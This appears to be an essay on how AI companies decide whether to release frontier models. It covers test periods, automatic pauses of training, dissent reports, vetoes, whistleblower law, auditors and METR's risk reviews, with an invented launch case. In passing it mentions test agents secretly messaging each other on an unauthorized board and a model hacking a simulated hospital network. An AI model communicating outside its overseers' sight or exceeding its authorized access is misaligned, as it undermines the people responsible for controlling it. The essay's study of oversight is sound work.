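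The two-week wait could still improve decisions as a side effect. Nobody at Anthropic has to decide in a hurry whether a new model is safe to use in capabilities research, and testers may find a problem in that time. But the commitment covers only that research. It would not by itself stop Anthropic from releasing the model to customers on the first day, or give the people approving a release more time.

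Extra time also helps only if staff use it well. Anthropic had separately delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay let the company move people to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is a poor guide to how serious the issues were, but it suggests that at least some of the time went to safety work. A company could also fill a waiting period with work on its next product, leaving its reviewers no rest.

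### When nobody answers an alert

Under OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines, the affected training should pause automatically if staff don't acknowledge a high-priority safety alert within a set time, according to 凤凰网. This protection works even if all staff are asleep, whereas OpenAI's 30-minute rule from August relied on staff to pause training. 凤凰网 also reports that OpenAI had begun putting the September guidelines into practice. OpenAI described them as initial and expects them to change.

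The weak point is that acknowledging an alert is much easier than understanding it. An engineer who wakes at 4 a.m. can press a button, intend to look into the problem and fall asleep again. Similarly, British train drivers approaching a caution signal have to acknowledge a warning, or the brakes come on, and some have acknowledged it out of habit and then passed a red signal. A stronger rule would pause the training again unless, within, say, another 30 minutes, someone recorded a reason for continuing and a second person agreed. Frequent false alarms would make this expensive and teach people to approve alerts without thinking.

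### Moving the rush earlier

The most serious objection to minimum periods is that people will rush before the period starts. If a company wants to launch on June 30 and must test for 30 days, its engineers have to finish the model by May 31. They may work 90-hour weeks in May instead of June.

Drug approvals show how a deadline can affect reviewers. A 1992 law led the US Food and Drug Administration to adopt deadlines for reviewing new drugs. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that approvals bunched in the last two months before a deadline, and that regulators later withdrew those drugs for safety reasons more often than other drugs. FDA staff disputed the data. The FDA's deadlines set a latest date rather than a minimum wait, but a test period also creates a deadline, because people have to finish the model before the period starts.

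Moving the rush earlier may still help, because testers can find an engineer's mistake in June, while a mistake by exhausted testers in the last week of June may reach customers. The benefit shrinks if the same people do both jobs. A safeguards team that works through May to finish its filters will be tired when it has to judge in June whether the filters work.

A company could check for this by comparing working hours in the month before testing starts with hours at the same stage of earlier launches, and with the hours of teams that have no launch coming. Timestamps on code and documents would show how much work people did after midnight, but would not record reading or phone calls. Managers should see only team totals, or staff will learn to hide their late work.

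If engineers keep making large changes after the test period has begun, or testers spend the first week on crashes and missing features, the company probably started the period before the model was ready. The company could also record how often it launches on the first day the minimum test period allows. One such launch means little, but if all of the last ten happened on that day, the company is probably scheduling only the minimum time for testing.

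## Procedures that protect independent judgment and dissent

A reviewer who has slept well and tested a model for a month may still keep her doubts to herself, or drop them when a colleague sounds confident. Several procedures make this less likely, and most take little effort. But a company can follow them and get no benefit, for example by asking for objections after everyone knows what the decision will be.

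### Writing views down first

The simplest procedure is for everyone to write down a view before hearing anyone else's. Two well-known methods build on this. In the nominal group technique, which Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed around 1970, members write down ideas silently, take turns reading them out one at a time until the list is complete, discuss what the items mean, and then rank them privately. In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, members answer questions anonymously without meeting, see a summary of the group's answers, and can revise their own over several rounds.

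Both methods make it harder for a group to simply follow its first speaker. They should also reduce the fear of disapproval, since Asch's participants made about a third as many errors when they answered in writing. Taking turns also brings out facts that only one person knows.

In a 1999 review of Delphi experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Compared with groups that just talked, Delphi groups were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, so these results are weak evidence of how well Delphi would work for experts judging a new model.

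Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found in 2010 that people who learned each other's preferences at the start paid less attention to the facts that came up afterward, and were less likely to find the best option. Opening a meeting by having everyone read out "launch" or "delay" could therefore make the discussion that follows less useful. It would be better for each reviewer to write down the facts that worry her and her estimate of the chance of serious harm, and for the chair to go through all the facts before revealing any estimates. An estimate also contains more information than a vote, since three reviewers who would all vote to launch might put the risk at 1%, 2% and 30%.

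Writing a view down makes people stick to it, which helps when the majority is wrong but hurts when a colleague has new evidence. Reviewers should therefore write a second estimate after the discussion and give a reason for any change. If someone lowers their estimate from 30% to 3% without giving a reason, the chair should ask for one.

The exercise becomes a formality if reviewers agree on their answers beforehand. The same happens if the chair looks only at the average, because a reviewer whose estimate is far from the others may be the only one who read the strange transcripts.

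### Letting the leader speak last

If the chief executive speaks first, everyone else may respond to that view instead of giving their own. British courts-martial traditionally dealt with this problem by having the most junior officer vote first.

In three experiments published in 2013, Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick made some team leaders feel powerful. Those leaders talked more, their team members saw them as less open and communicated less, and the teams performed worse. The harm almost disappeared when the researchers reminded leaders that everyone on the team might have something to contribute. The teams were temporary, so the results don't show how much a reminder would help a chief executive whose staff have known her for years.

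A leader who speaks last shouldn't hold back facts. If she knows that a rival is about to launch or that a customer has reported a problem, she can tell the group at the start without saying yet which decision she prefers.

Having the leader speak last does little good if everyone already knows what the leader wants. A chief executive who has announced a release date has in effect already given her opinion, even if she says nothing until the end of the meeting. The Washington Post reported that in 2024 OpenAI invited staff to the launch party for GPT-4o before testing of the model had begun.

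### Assigned critics and real dissenters

If nobody objects to a plan, a group can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against it, whatever her own view. Charles Schwenk combined the available experiments in 1990 and found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with only an expert's recommendation.

Another method, dialectical inquiry, has one side build a rival plan on opposite assumptions and then debate it. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared this method with devil's advocacy in 25 groups working on a complex planning task (*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*). The groups with devil's advocates produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans, which could be a problem shortly before a launch.

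Real dissenters seem to do more good than either method. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth in which participants considered a compensation case. Each participant learned that two others agreed with her that the award should be low. In some versions, another person argued for a high award, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The experimenters wrote the arguments in advance, so the dissenter and the devil's advocate made the same ones. The devil's advocate mostly prompted participants to think of more support for their original view, while the real dissenter made them consider other views.

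Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, examined whether it matters what the group knows about the advocate's own opinion. They compared a real dissenter with three devil's advocates: one whose opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with her assigned argument, and one known to agree with it. The real dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three advocates, including the one known to agree with her argument.

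Nemeth suggests in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a sincere belief stimulates other people's thinking, and that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending.

An experiment that Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues published in 2002 resembles a release committee more closely because its 201 participants were employees and managers. Groups of three chose what further information to read before making a business decision. Disagreement among members did more than a devil's advocate to keep groups from reading mainly what supported their favorite option.

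Companies should therefore look first for someone who really disagrees, and appoint a devil's advocate only if they can't find one. They should also avoid giving that role to someone with real doubts, because colleagues can then treat the objections as a performance. James Thomson, a former White House aide, described in 1968 how the senior official George Ball began to doubt the Vietnam War and his colleagues made him the in-house devil's advocate. This let Ball feel he had argued his case and the others feel they had heard it, while the war continued to escalate.

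### Imagining that the launch failed

In a premortem, the chair asks the group to imagine that a year has passed and the launch has been a disaster. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down why, then they take turns reading their reasons aloud. Because the chair has asked everyone for a reason, giving one doesn't make a person seem negative. This should help most when several people have doubts and each thinks no one else does.

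The idea draws on an experiment that Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. People gave longer and more specific explanations for an event when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as only possible. Whether they imagined it in the past or the future made little difference. The experiment did not test whether anyone's explanations were correct, so it does not support the claim, often made in popular accounts, that the method makes people 30% better at identifying why something will fail.

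In 2010 Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who used other methods, such as listing its pros and cons. Losing confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, and a premortem could make a committee too pessimistic about a safe model. One remedy is to hold a second premortem, in which the committee imagines that the company delayed the launch and that the delay was a mistake.

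Vague answers are the usual sign that people are doing a premortem for show. "Communication broke down" could explain any failure, while "agents in the test found a way to message each other" gives someone something specific to check. The chair could choose the three most worrying reasons, assign someone to investigate each, and record what changed as a result. If ten premortems in a row have changed nothing, they probably aren't worth holding.

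### Checklists

Checklists help with a simpler failure, in which people skip a step they know they should take. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud at three points. Staff confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, introduce themselves, and mention anything that worries them.

In a study published in 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell from 1.5% of 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted the checklist to 0.8% of 3,955 patients afterward. *Surgical checklists*, a paper on how staff use the checklist, reports the study's results as a 47% reduction in deaths and a 36% reduction in complications.

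Hospitals in Ontario later adopted surgical checklists after the province required them to report publicly how often they used one. A 2014 study by David Urbach and colleagues covered 101 of these hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations before adoption and more than 100,000 after. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a relative drop of 8.5% that could be due to chance, and complications barely changed. The results were compatible with a reduction in deaths of up to about 20%, well short of 47%.

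The earlier study may have overestimated the benefit. It had no control group, its result rests on only about 90 deaths, and staff knew that researchers were watching them. Ontario's hospitals were also safer to begin with, so they had less to gain. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation* suggests this explanation after finding almost 30% lower odds of death at a Chilean hospital that adopted the checklist.

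Ontario's hospitals may also have ticked off the checklist's items without changing much. They reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher, argued that full use was unlikely so soon. In his view, ticking off an item helps a patient only if staff carry out the action.

Arvid Haugen and colleagues ran a stronger test at two Norwegian hospitals, where surgical departments adopted the checklist in random order. They reported in 2015 that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

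Results elsewhere vary. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies, including one across 28 European countries that found no clear relationship between checklist use and deaths. According to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, deaths among surgical patients in Scotland fell by 36.6%, with no similar improvement among other patients. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety program, so other changes may have contributed.

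A release checklist could catch a crashed test that nobody reran or a monitor that somebody had switched off, but the committee would still have to interpret ambiguous results. "Which tests crashed, and who reran them?" is hard to answer without looking, so it is a better checklist question than "Are the tests complete?", which invites a quick yes.

### Advice and vetoes

These procedures all improve what decision-makers hear, but decision-makers can still ignore it. The New York Times reported on emails in which two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring. The employees could only advise, and the executives kept to their schedule. Someone with a veto, by contrast, can stop a plan alone.

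An independent technical authority makes the final decisions on technical requirements and works outside the team that wants to go ahead. After the Columbia accident, the investigation board recommended that NASA create an authority with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule, which would decide on every waiver of the shuttle's technical requirements. Before Challenger, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, had waived a launch restriction on the boosters for six flights in a row. Under the board's proposal, he would have needed approval for each waiver from someone with no stake in launching.

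A veto is useless if its holder gives in. The night before the Challenger accident, George Hardy of NASA said he wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice, so Thiokol effectively had a veto. Its managers gave it up after half an hour, and Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who opposed the launch, couldn't veto it himself. A veto should therefore belong to someone who understands the evidence and whose career doesn't depend on the people who want to launch.

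OpenAI's advisory group cannot veto releases, since the chief executive can decide without it. The training guidelines that OpenAI published on September 28, 2026, set stronger checks on training runs. After a team writes the safety case for a frontier reinforcement learning run, a colleague writes a "dissent report", looking for weaknesses in the case and estimating the risk separately. The team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the safety case, and each of them can block the run, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case, the company should be ready to pause all the affected training immediately.

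The dissent report is a written form of devil's advocacy. Its advantages are that the critic has to commit to an estimate and the team can't ignore her. Nemeth's results suggest that the report would work better if the company assigned it to a colleague who already had doubts.

The three vetoes may be less independent than they appear from the job titles. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report*, a newsletter article by aidatumpoint, describes a reorganization that put OpenAI's safety teams under a vice president of research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer. In August 2026 OpenAI told The Next Web that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. If the head of safety still reports to that vice president, one veto holder could be subordinate to another.

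The guidelines also make the leaders of a training run responsible for its safety case and for handling any incident, and 凤凰网 reports that this should count in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to be careful, but also to describe an incident as minor.

### How many good releases a veto blocks

Suppose three reviewers each catch half of the releases with a serious problem and wrongly object to 10% of sound ones. If they judge independently and any one of them can block a release, all three miss a problem 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time, so together they catch 87.5%. But all three approve a sound release 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time, so they block 27% of sound releases.

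| Rule | Problems caught | Sound releases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 50% | 10% |
| Any one of three can block | 87.5% | 27% |
| Two of three must object | 50% | 2.8% |
| All three must object | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| Any one of three can block, but they always agree | 50% | 10% |

Real reviewers probably fall somewhere between independence and complete agreement, since they all read the same safety case.

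The value of the vetoes depends on how common serious problems are and how much harm they do. If 10 of every 100 planned releases have a serious problem, three independent vetoes stop about 4 more bad releases than a single reviewer would, but also about 15 more sound ones. The vetoes are then worthwhile if letting a bad release through does more than about four times as much harm as blocking a sound one. If only 1 release in 100 is bad, it has to do about 45 times as much harm. The severe harms in OpenAI's framework, such as thousands of deaths, would easily exceed that ratio, especially since a blocked release is usually delayed for more testing rather than cancelled.

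Reviewers may also become reluctant to use their vetoes. Executives who see a quarter of their sound launches blocked will probably push reviewers to object less, or appoint more agreeable ones. If each reviewer then holds back half her objections, the three together catch 58% of problems, only slightly more than one outspoken reviewer catches alone.

Companies can reduce the harm from wrong vetoes without discouraging correct ones. They could require a reviewer who blocks a release to write down what evidence would change her mind, so that the company knows what to test. They should also let any of the three reviewers pause or withdraw a model alone, since requiring all three to agree would make it harder to stop one.

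### Reporting a concern past a manager

Engineers who notice a problem are often not on the committee that decides on release, and their managers may not pass the concern on. These engineers need a way to reach someone with power over the decision without risking their jobs.

The best-known system for protecting people who report safety problems is in aviation. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report hazards and their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot files a report within ten days. An AI company would find it harder to protect people's identities. If only four engineers have seen a log file, anyone who knows that could guess that one of them wrote an anonymous report about it.

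OpenAI's staff have some reason to be wary of raising concerns. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, the former researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner said that human resources gave him an official warning for sharing a security memo with the board. OpenAI later dismissed him but said this was not because of the concerns he had raised.

After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, Tomek Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, the group investigating the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

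Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. The company should do so regardless of who is right about the dismissals, because employees who are unsure of the rules will probably say less than the rules allow.

### What the law protects

American whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report that someone has broken the law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that this leaves a gap, because releasing a dangerous model may be legal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that government employees generally have stronger protection than employees of private companies, which build most frontier models.

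Contracts can also keep people from speaking out. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, not because the law required it to.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who have reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if those activities are legal. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and update their directors on its reports at least once a quarter, though a launch sprint could begin and end between two updates.

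Late amendments to California's AI law narrowed whom it protects as whistleblowers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final version covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include safety testers, but it may not include contractors or a product engineer who happens to see agents using an unauthorized message board.

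The required level of danger is another obstacle. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a "substantial and specific danger" may be hard to prove when experts disagree so much about AI. Federal law uses similar wording for contractors' employees. The paper discusses a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. That standard would better suit a reviewer who has a few worrying transcripts and no explanation for them.

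Staff may find it easier to make their case when a company breaks its own rules. California's law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so skipping a promised step can be a violation even if the model turns out to be harmless. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to comply with this law, and the framework also covers some internal uses of models.

Even people whom the law protects may struggle to show why they lost their jobs. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is true. European Union rules help by requiring the employer to prove that the harm had another cause when someone reports a breach and then suffers harm at work. The rules also cover contractors,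 and since August 2026 they have applied to breaches of the EU's AI law.

Congress was still considering whistleblower proposals in August 2026. The next month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Beri and Baker concluded that whistleblower programs work better when they pay rewards, protect people from retaliation, accept anonymous reports, have enough staff and money, and advise people who are deciding whether to come forward. But everyone in their sample came forward, so the cases provide only indirect evidence about what would persuade people who stay silent.

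Before a release, legal protection against retaliation helps mainly by making an adviser less afraid to object in the meeting, because a retaliation case can take years and the launch may be days away.

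## Applying the procedures to a release decision

This section follows one release decision from start to finish. The company and all the numbers are invented. An AI company plans to launch a new model at 10 a.m. on a Friday. Its last five models caused no serious harm. The team is in the fourth week of a sprint, and most of its members, including the chief executive, have been sleeping about five hours a night. At 5 p.m. on Thursday, outside testers report that the model, using a new hacking tool, broke into a simulated hospital network in 2 of 20 attempts. It had failed all 100 attempts without the tool.

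### The ordinary meeting

The chief executive calls a meeting for 9 p.m. and opens it by asking whether there is any reason not to launch in the morning. The head of product says that the model's two successes in 20 attempts could be luck. Nobody works out that if its true success rate were 1%, it would have less than a 2% chance of succeeding at least twice in 20 attempts.

The cybersecurity lead knows that three other attempts failed only at the last step, and the safeguards lead knows that nobody has tested the company's filters against requests from this tool. Each considers their own fact too minor to delay a launch, so neither mentions it. The chief executive asks whether anyone can show that the model is dangerous. Nobody can, so the model launches on time. Nobody has lied or broken a rule, and the minutes record that everyone agreed.

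### The same week with the procedures

This time, the company writes down what it will do about each possible result a month before the launch. If the model breaks into the simulated network at least twice in any 20 attempts, the testers must run another 200, which takes three days. If more than 10 of those succeed, the company won't launch. Thursday's result meets the condition for a rerun, so the testers start it that evening.

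Fixing the numbers in advance makes it harder for tired people to decide on Thursday night that 10% is acceptable. But the team can choose the numbers badly. If the model's true success rate is 10%, the first test would miss the problem 39% of the time, because 20 attempts would produce fewer than two successes. The longer test would miss it less than 1% of the time. Criteria also can't cover a danger that nobody foresaw.

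The head of product asks for a waiver so that the company can launch without the rerun. Nobody may grant one on the day a result arrives, so the meeting moves to Friday morning. If the company then refuses the waiver, waiting overnight will not have lost any time, because the testers were working anyway.

The chief executive has slept 10 hours over the last two nights. Under the company's roster, a deputy takes over whenever the chief executive has slept less than 12 hours in the last 48. The deputy has skipped the late meetings for two weeks, slept normally and read the reports.

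Before anyone speaks on Friday, five reviewers each write down the facts that worry them and estimate the chance that the model has a usable hacking ability. Their estimates are 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 40%. The deputy goes through the facts first, and the near misses and the untested filters come up. The reviewers then write second estimates of 10%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 40%. The median estimate has risen from 10% to 25%, and the deputy refuses the waiver.

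The head of product still disagrees. She records that she expects fewer than five successes in the rerun, because the simulated network may have a flaw. On Sunday evening the testers report three successes. Somebody had left a password in the simulated network, and both of Thursday's successes had relied on it. The deputy waits until morning and launches the model at 10 a.m. on Monday.

The delay prevented nothing, and the head of product was right. Waiting was still a good decision, because nobody knew about the password on Friday. Her written forecast remains useful. If her estimates prove more accurate than her colleagues' over several launches, the company should give them more weight.

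No trial has tested this combination of steps, and the evidence for the individual steps varies.

| Step | What supports it | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed before results | NASA's repeated waivers before Challenger | Analogy |
| Private written judgments | Experiments in which people wrote an answer before hearing the group's | Trials, mostly on simple tasks |
| Rested deputy | Sleep experiments and duty limits for pilots | Trials for the harm from sleep loss, analogy for the handover |
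| One night's delay | Recovery after a single sleepless night | Trials for an all-nighter, reasoning for a long sprint |
| Recorded dissent | Experiments with real dissenters | Trials for voicing dissent, reasoning for recording it |
| Weighing the cost of delay | Arithmetic | Reasoning |

### When a delay is worth its cost

The deputy needed some way to decide whether a 25% chance justified three days. A delay is worth it when:

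cut in the probability of harm × size of the harm > cost per day × number of days

If each day of delay costs $10 million and the harm would cost $10 billion, a three-day delay costs $30 million. To be worth it, the delay has to cut the probability of harm by more than 0.3 percentage points, because 0.3% of $10 billion is $30 million.

The rule depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk, which may be much less than the total risk. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If the company would learn nothing and change nothing in three days, waiting would postpone the launch without reducing that chance.

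For the invented model, suppose that a real hacking ability would lead to a $10 billion attack 5% of the time, that the rerun would reliably reveal it, and that the company could then remove the danger. With a 25% chance that the ability is real, the delay cuts the probability of an attack by 1.25 points, which is worth $125 million. If the repair takes ten more days, a 25% chance of needing it adds $25 million to the expected cost of waiting, for a total of $55 million. Waiting is still clearly better. On these assumptions, it is worthwhile unless the chance that the ability is real is below 7.5%. Two of the five reviewers had estimated a chance lower than that before they heard the others' facts.

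Some harms are hard to express in dollars. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so a thousand deaths would count as about $13 billion. This makes it possible to compare the deaths with the cost of a delay, but it doesn't account for the fact that the people who died never agreed to the risk. It also doesn't cover harms such as a lasting loss of control over AI systems.

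The rule is useless for the worst harms. Against a $1 trillion disaster, the same three-day delay would have to cut the probability by only 0.003 percentage points, or 3 in 100,000, to be worthwhile, and no committee can estimate risks that finely. For such harms, a company would do better to set a risk limit in advance and treat a model as over the limit unless the company can rule that out.

Waiting also harms people outside the company, such as a hospital that could have used the new model to repair its security flaws. If customers would lose benefits worth another $40 million a day, the three days would cost $150 million, and the delay would need to cut the risk by 1.5 percentage points to be worth it, which is more than it does in this example. But customers can usually keep using the previous model or a rival's, so they lose only the improvement. The company's lost sales are also partly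 a rival's gain, which makes the delay cheaper for society than for the company.

### Stopping and starting

Many people should be able to stop a release quickly, while approving one should take longer and need more agreement. This is because a company can reverse a mistaken pause within hours but can't undo an attack on a hospital that its model helped carry out. An engineer who sees something strange at midnight, for example, should be able to pause the release without first finding three executives. If a one-day pause costs $10 million and the possible harm is $10 billion, the pause is worthwhile if it cuts the probability of that harm by more than 0.1 percentage points.

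Giving more people the power to pause a model will cause more false alarms. If 20 people can each pause a model and each does so wrongly once in 100 weeks, at least one wrong pause will occur in about 18% of weeks. If each wrong pause lasts a day, these pauses will cost about $2 million a week on average. The company can limit this cost by having a second person review every pause within a day. It shouldn't punish an engineer for an honest mistake, or others will hesitate to pause a model.

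Restarting paused work should follow the same rules as a release, because it is a new decision to accept the risk, even though it can feel like a return to normal. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests although its leaders hadn't yet grasped what the agents were doing.

Withdrawing a model is more complicated once customers depend on it, since a hospital, for example, might be using it to defend its network. The company could block the dangerous functions first, or move customers to an older model. It has to prepare these options before launch, because nobody will have time to build them during an emergency.

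### Who can overrule a chief executive

A chief executive can ignore all of these procedures if nobody can stop him. In the hypothetical case, he could phone the deputy at midnight and tell her to grant the waiver.

The board could overrule him, but its power may be weaker than it looks. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A board also can't act on Thursday's test result unless somebody has a duty to report it immediately. Outside bodies don't always use their formal powers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so, according to the blogger Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

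Outside auditors may soon provide another check. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

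According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have since agreed on dates. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each due to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the January date to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and could start before there are any minimum standards to check.

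An auditor probably couldn't have stopped the Friday launch, but could establish afterward whether the company wrote its criteria before seeing the results, who asked for waivers, and whether the deputy really had slept. Those facts are much easier to check than whether the model was safe.

METR has tried to check the harder judgment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." An executive who read only the conclusion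 would miss that it might not apply to the next, more capable model.

Their review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it, though it removed nothing. METR had more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had disagreed more sharply with Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

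These reviews show that an outside evaluator will contradict a company in public. But they came out more than three months after the July date they covered, too late for a launch decision. METR staff who work inside the company could react faster. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six of them have had nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team since October 15, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

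Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that such an arrangement couldn't work because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. The promise not to veto publication answers part of this objection, but METR still can't block a release.

Publishing the evidence would let other scientists judge whether an evaluator had been too friendly. Cotra makes this argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) because evaluators have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI and have to rely heavily on judgment. Companies have a reason to resist. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying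 that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take them largely on trust.

### Companies or the state

The US government can test some models early, but only if companies agree. According to *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026), a June 2026 order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the signing of the industry accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

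There are good arguments for leaving the decision with companies. Their staff know the models best and can act within hours, as OpenAI did when it paused work on Astra. Governments can also misuse control over testing. Nolan (2026) reported critics' concern that Washington might be deciding which companies get a head start by keeping its testing framework private. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that in September the White House asked the two companies to keep new models from British government testers until American officials had examined them. Complying would have meant fewer independent checks before launch.

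OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that companies will sometimes give up a product for safety. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave the company credit for this but thought it negligent to rely on any private company to make such decisions. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and weaker rivals have even more reason to rush.

A company's promise to stop also depends on its willingness to keep it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a critic's complaint that Anthropic had dropped its commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is valuable when a rule is badly written, but an executive under pressure will often think the rule is badly written. In November, Amodei himself called for a law that would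 let the government block risky training.

Better procedures also don't change a company's incentives. If the company in the invented case would bear only a tenth of the damage from an attack, waiting was worth $12.5 million to it, less than the $30 million cost of the rerun alone. Even a rested and well-informed chief executive could therefore have launched on Friday.

Making companies pay for all the harm they cause would correct this without an official approving each launch, but a company can't fully pay for a disaster that costs more than the company owns. For models that might cause harm on that scale, somebody outside the company should probably be able to block a release, while the company keeps the power to stop one at any time. Officials have biases too. They may be too cautious because the public blames them more for a disaster than for a delayed benefit, or too hasty because they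 want their country to stay ahead. They can also be tired and short of time, so a government that took over the decision would need its own rested deputies and written dissents.
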